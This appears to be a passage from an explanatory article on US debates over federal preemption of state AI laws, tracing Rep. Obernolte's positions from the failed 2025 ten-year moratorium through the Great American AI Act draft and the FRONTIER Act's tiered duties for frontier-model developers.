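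The rule also matters for votes. Bera told The Ripon Society that a federal framework was the right thing "as opposed to 50 different states", though the politics would be difficult. He wanted guardrails that protect people without stifling innovation. In December 2025, Lieu did not oppose preemption, but he wanted a "reasonable standard" first and said state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). He called the patchwork of state laws "not ideal" but thought states were justified in acting until Congress did.

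The task force's chairman and co-chairman stated nearly the same condition ten months apart. They had not settled how much federal law would count as "something", and the 2025 moratorium made that question urgent.

### Issue by issue

Obernolte told Route Fifty that he wants Congress to take each AI issue in turn and decide which level of government is responsible. He gave the example of AI used to set insurance rates, asking, "is that a state issue? Is that a federal issue?" He opposes setting one floor or one ceiling for all of AI, saying that broad federal minimums or maximums could themselves produce a patchwork of state laws. Even a ceiling could do so if states were free to choose any rule beneath it.

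Suppose car insurers use an AI model to set premiums, and Congress is considering requiring them to tell customers. Colorado wants to require this notice and a test of the model for racial bias, while Wyoming wants no rule at all.

| Federal design | Insurer's duties in Colorado | Insurer's duties in Wyoming |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, with notice as the minimum | Notice and bias test | Notice |
| Ceiling, with notice as the maximum | Notice only | None |
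| Issue by issue, with insurance pricing left to the states | Notice and bias test | None |
| Issue by issue, with insurance pricing made purely federal | Whatever Congress requires | The same |

Only the last design guarantees the uniformity that Obernolte says companies need. If Congress gives the issue to the states, insurers face as many different rules as before, though they know whose rules to follow.

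Congress addressed his insurance question in 1945, the year after the Supreme Court held that insurance can be interstate commerce. It passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which leaves most insurance regulation to the states. Under the Act, a federal law generally does not override a state's insurance law unless the federal law specifically concerns insurance. A general federal ceiling on AI rules that didn't mention insurance would therefore probably leave Colorado's bias test in force. To override it, Congress would have to address insurance by name, which is a good argument for Obernolte's method.

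The example supports the rest of his case less well. Insurers sell across the country, yet for eighty years Congress has chosen to accept separate state rules for them. His preference for leaving AI to the agencies that know each field also favors state regulation here, because the states have the experienced insurance regulators. No federal agency approves car insurance rates, so a federal takeover would require building that expertise in Washington.

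The method also needs a rule for issues that Congress has not yet reached. Obernolte expected the sorting to take several laws, as Congress carved out some issues, discovered others it had missed, and passed another bill. If states keep control in the meantime, most of the patchwork of state laws survives until Congress finishes. Removing that control would give companies relief at once, but residents may have no protection while they wait. By February 2026 he was saying that the federal government "needs to go first and define where the lanes are", and that states could then innovate in theirs, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026).

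In his testimony, Thierer proposes a simpler dividing line, between developing AI and using it. Congress would override state rules on frontier models, partly because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal ones. It would also stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments for bias before a system is in use. States could still punish harmful uses under their general laws. Congress would not have to sort dozens of separate issues, but some laws would fall on both sides of the line. For example, a state law that lets employers use a hiring tool only after its maker has tested it for bias would regulate both the employer's use of the tool and the maker's development of it.

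## The 2025 moratorium and the 2026 bills

In February 2025 Obernolte said that Congress could not preempt "something with nothing". Three months later he helped write a proposal to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, introduced this moratorium as part of that year's budget bill. According to Privacy Daily, Guthrie said Obernolte had been instrumental in drafting it.

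### What the moratorium covered

The House version would have barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban would have lasted ten years from the bill's enactment (McDermott Will & Emery, *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*, 2025). Automated decision systems include software that scores or ranks people, so the ban would have covered much more than chatbots.

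The main exemptions covered three kinds of law:

- Laws meant to "remove legal impediments to, or facilitate the deployment or operation of" AI, in the words quoted by News From The States.
- General laws that placed the same requirements on AI as on other systems doing a comparable job.
- Laws with criminal penalties. Republicans added this exemption before the House vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

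If a landlord had used software to rank people applying for an apartment, a state could still have sued the landlord for lying to them, because the law against deception applies with or without software. But the state could not have enforced a civil law requiring landlords to tell applicants that an AI system had ranked them.

### From committee to the Senate floor

The committee approved the moratorium on 14 May 2025. IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* (2025) gives the vote on the moratorium as 29 to 24, and The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) gives 30 to 24 for the budget bill that contained it. The full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). That vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium,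 since most of the argument over the bill concerned taxes and spending.

Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from budget bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy goals. At the committee meeting, Obernolte tried to address this by saying the moratorium was needed to "safeguard" $500 million that the bill gave the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with AI, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). The connection was weak, because a state law on hiring software has little to do with the Commerce Department's computers.

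In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban, then agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including ones on child safety. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) also reports.

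### Would consumer protection laws have survived?

Obernolte told NOTUS that state laws on consumer protection and fraudulent business practices would "still be enforceable against the deployment of AI", according to Stocktonia. The moratorium's text supports him. Zeve Sanderson, who directs a center on social media and politics at New York University, worried that states could not act if a lender's AI set discriminatory mortgage rates. But a general ban on lending discrimination would have applied to the AI as it does to a loan officer. Only a law written for AI, such as a duty to test the lender's model for bias, would have been unenforceable.

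On 16 May, 40 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject the moratorium. Four days later, Obernolte told Privacy Daily that general consumer protection was exempt and called that part of their argument "spurious". His reply didn't address their main complaint. The laws they were defending included some aimed specifically at AI, such as those on deepfakes that mislead voters and algorithms used to set rents. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing many of these. Obernolte's own account confirms this, since he said the exemption protected laws that "don't specifically target artificial intelligence".

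It was less clear whether the exemptions covered privacy law. Many state privacy statutes are general but contain special rules on automated profiling. KQED (2025) reported that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubted that courts would read the exemptions as protecting such statutes. She also testified that traditional consumer law cannot address every harm specific to AI. If she was right, Obernolte's assurance was accurate, but the exemptions offered less protection than it implied.

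### Nothing in return

The moratorium did not meet Obernolte's condition that Congress replace state law with something, because it set no safety, disclosure or testing rules for AI companies. He defended it by saying it would be brief. He told NOTUS that he hoped Congress would pass comprehensive regulation in "months, not years", and that "the idea is to replace the moratorium with the federal framework".

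The moratorium's text did nothing to make Congress act, and the moratorium would have lasted ten years either way. By December 2026, 17 months after the budget bill became law, Congress had still not enacted a comprehensive framework. Obernolte could have asked for a one-year pause, which would have fitted his stated purpose much better.

Lori Trahan, who later wrote two AI proposals with Obernolte, thought a moratorium would make Congress even less likely to act. She agreed at a hearing that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers. But companies wanting relief from state laws have a reason to accept federal regulation in exchange, and the moratorium would have given them the relief first. Governor Polis of Colorado disagreed. His spokesman told IAPP that he generally supported a federal moratorium "to give Congress a chance to figure this out".

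Supporters of preemption also argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who joined Obernolte's 2026 proposals, warned that the country could regulate itself "into falling behind China" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). This is a reason to worry about state laws that slow the development of leading models, but a poor reason to suspend a state's rules on rent-setting software.

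### Obernolte's accounts of the moratorium

In May 2025 Obernolte told NOTUS he was confident the moratorium would be in the final budget bill. On 20 May he told Privacy Daily that Republicans had made a "pretty straightforward case" that it belonged there under the Senate's rules. On 26 June, five days before the Senate removed it, he said at a hearing that it would allow more self-driving cars on the road, according to Bloomberg Government's *Self-Driving Cars Seen Benefiting From AI Rule Pause in Tax Bill* (2025). After the defeat he told Punchbowl News that he still wanted comprehensive regulation with a role for the states.

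Obernolte gave a different account in February 2026, when he told the Incompas conference that the moratorium had been "a messaging amendment", a proposal offered to make a point, and that "we never expected" to get it out of committee. He was "shocked" when the committee approved it, "flabbergasted when it got off the floor of the House", and not at all surprised when the Senate removed it, Route Fifty reported.

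Obernolte has been consistent about the moratorium's purpose. In 2025 he described it as a step toward a federal framework, so his later remark that it "was never intended to be a long-term solution" is fair, although the text set its length at ten years.

His statements about the moratorium's chances are harder to reconcile. Stocktonia's copy of the NOTUS story is undated and doesn't mention the committee vote, so the interview may have come before or after it. If it came before, his confidence contradicts his claim that he never expected the moratorium to leave committee. If it came after, the surprise of that vote could have made him optimistic. But he was confident about the final bill, which had to pass both the House and the Senate, and this conflicts with his later surprise at the House result and lack of surprise at the Senate result.

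Obernolte's 2026 account probably plays down how seriously he tried to pass the moratorium in 2025. He had an argument for how it would survive the Byrd rule, which a proposal meant only to start a conversation would not need. He may have expressed more confidence to NOTUS than he felt, as politicians often do, but his conduct still looks like an effort to make law.

### Trump's executive order

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 directing officials to identify state AI laws they considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot preempt state law the way an act of Congress can, so the administration also had to seek legislation. The order listed subjects to be left to the states, including child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' purchases of AI.

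Obernolte called this list "very helpful" and hoped it would reassure people that there would be "state lanes for regulation". He also liked the order's call for Congress and the administration to work together. By then he wanted preemption and federal rules "at the same time in the same piece of legislation", and the moratorium had not combined the two. He hoped Congress could go straight to a framework without another moratorium.

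### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft, to get comments before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported it. According to Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April, had persuaded her to support the bill.

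The draft's main duties apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer with more than $50 million in annual revenue would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a federally licensed auditor to check it every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

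In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model for three years. They could still enforce general laws and laws on what happens after a model's release, such as how companies offer it to the public. The clearest targets were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, which impose transparency and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could override all three.

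Bullock, who studies AI law at LawAI, thought the draft would override much more. He expected courts to look at a law's practical effect, and cited *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). In that case, federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state law on offering chatbots to children might be overridden if companies could obey it only by training their models differently.

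He also listed laws that the draft would almost certainly override, including a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and parts of Colorado's new AI law. The draft preempted state laws on the development of any model but imposed duties only on frontier developers, so for many smaller developers it would have repeated the moratorium's mistake of removing state law without replacing it.

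Bullock called the draft's safety rules the best federal framework yet proposed, because federal agencies have far more expertise than state ones and could write detailed standards for auditors. But he judged the draft harmful on balance unless its preemption were narrower. He also found that the whistleblower section protected only people who reported violations of federal law, and that the draft did not make clear what would happen if a company ignored its auditor's advice.

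The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft. A group of House Democrats working on AI said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and child safety advocates feared losing state laws. When the draft was released, Houchin said it preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children". It did preserve state laws on how companies offer AI to children, but it was unclear whether it preserved laws that would affect a model's training.

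### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It keeps the frontier-model part of the June draft and changes much of it. The bill sorts developers whose models cross the same computing threshold into three tiers:

| Developer | Size, over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum revenue or spending | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
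| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a plan for catastrophic risks, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also have a licensed organization assess, at least every six months, whether its safety measures are adequate |

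A yearly audit can find that a company followed its plan perfectly even if the plan was poor. Only the largest companies would have outsiders regularly judge whether their plans were good enough.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each. This would be the only way for the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This limit on executive power looks like a response to June, when the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock wrote that, in practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public.

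The FRONTIER Act preempts state law more narrowly than the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting connected with catastrophic risk. The bill expressly lets them keep general laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for minors and rules for their own agencies. State attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

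The central requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws fall within those three areas. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing state duties would survive, but a court would probably reject that argument, because the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such rules and its sponsors want a single national standard.

| | Moratorium, as the House passed it | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
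|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Most laws specific to AI | Laws specifically regulating model development | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
| Federal rules in return | None | Rules for frontier developers | Rules for frontier developers, plus emergency orders |
| Length of preemption | Ten years | Three years | No end date |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest of the three to what Obernolte had asked for in February 2025. It makes a few defined issues federal and provides a federal rule for nearly everything it takes away from the states. Bullock had written that this kind of one-for-one exchange would be "a very reasonable compromise". One gap is in incident reporting, where the bill bans state rules for all AI models but requires reports only for frontier models. If a smaller model were stolen, the bill would not require its maker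 to report the theft and would stop states from requiring it.

Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both texts, credited the changes to comments from researchers, experts and civil society groups, according to Obernolte's office. The protection for state laws on minors addresses the child safety advocates' concerns, and the shorter deadline for incident reports matches the New York and Illinois laws. The bill addresses Bullock's other complaints only in part. It drops the whistleblower section, though state whistleblower laws would probably remain in force. An outside assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. For less urgent problems, the company must explain how it will respond to the assessor's advice, but the bill sets no penalty for not following that advice.

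The lack of an end date makes another flaw more serious. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the federal duties, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### The bill's prospects

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committees that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

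The bill will expire if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. It is unlikely to become law because it still needs to pass both chambers and only a month is left. Bullock noted that neither lead sponsor of the June draft appeared to have the backing of party leaders. But three Republicans and three Democrats have now agreed on a specific exchange of state rules for federal ones, something the 2024 task force never attempted.
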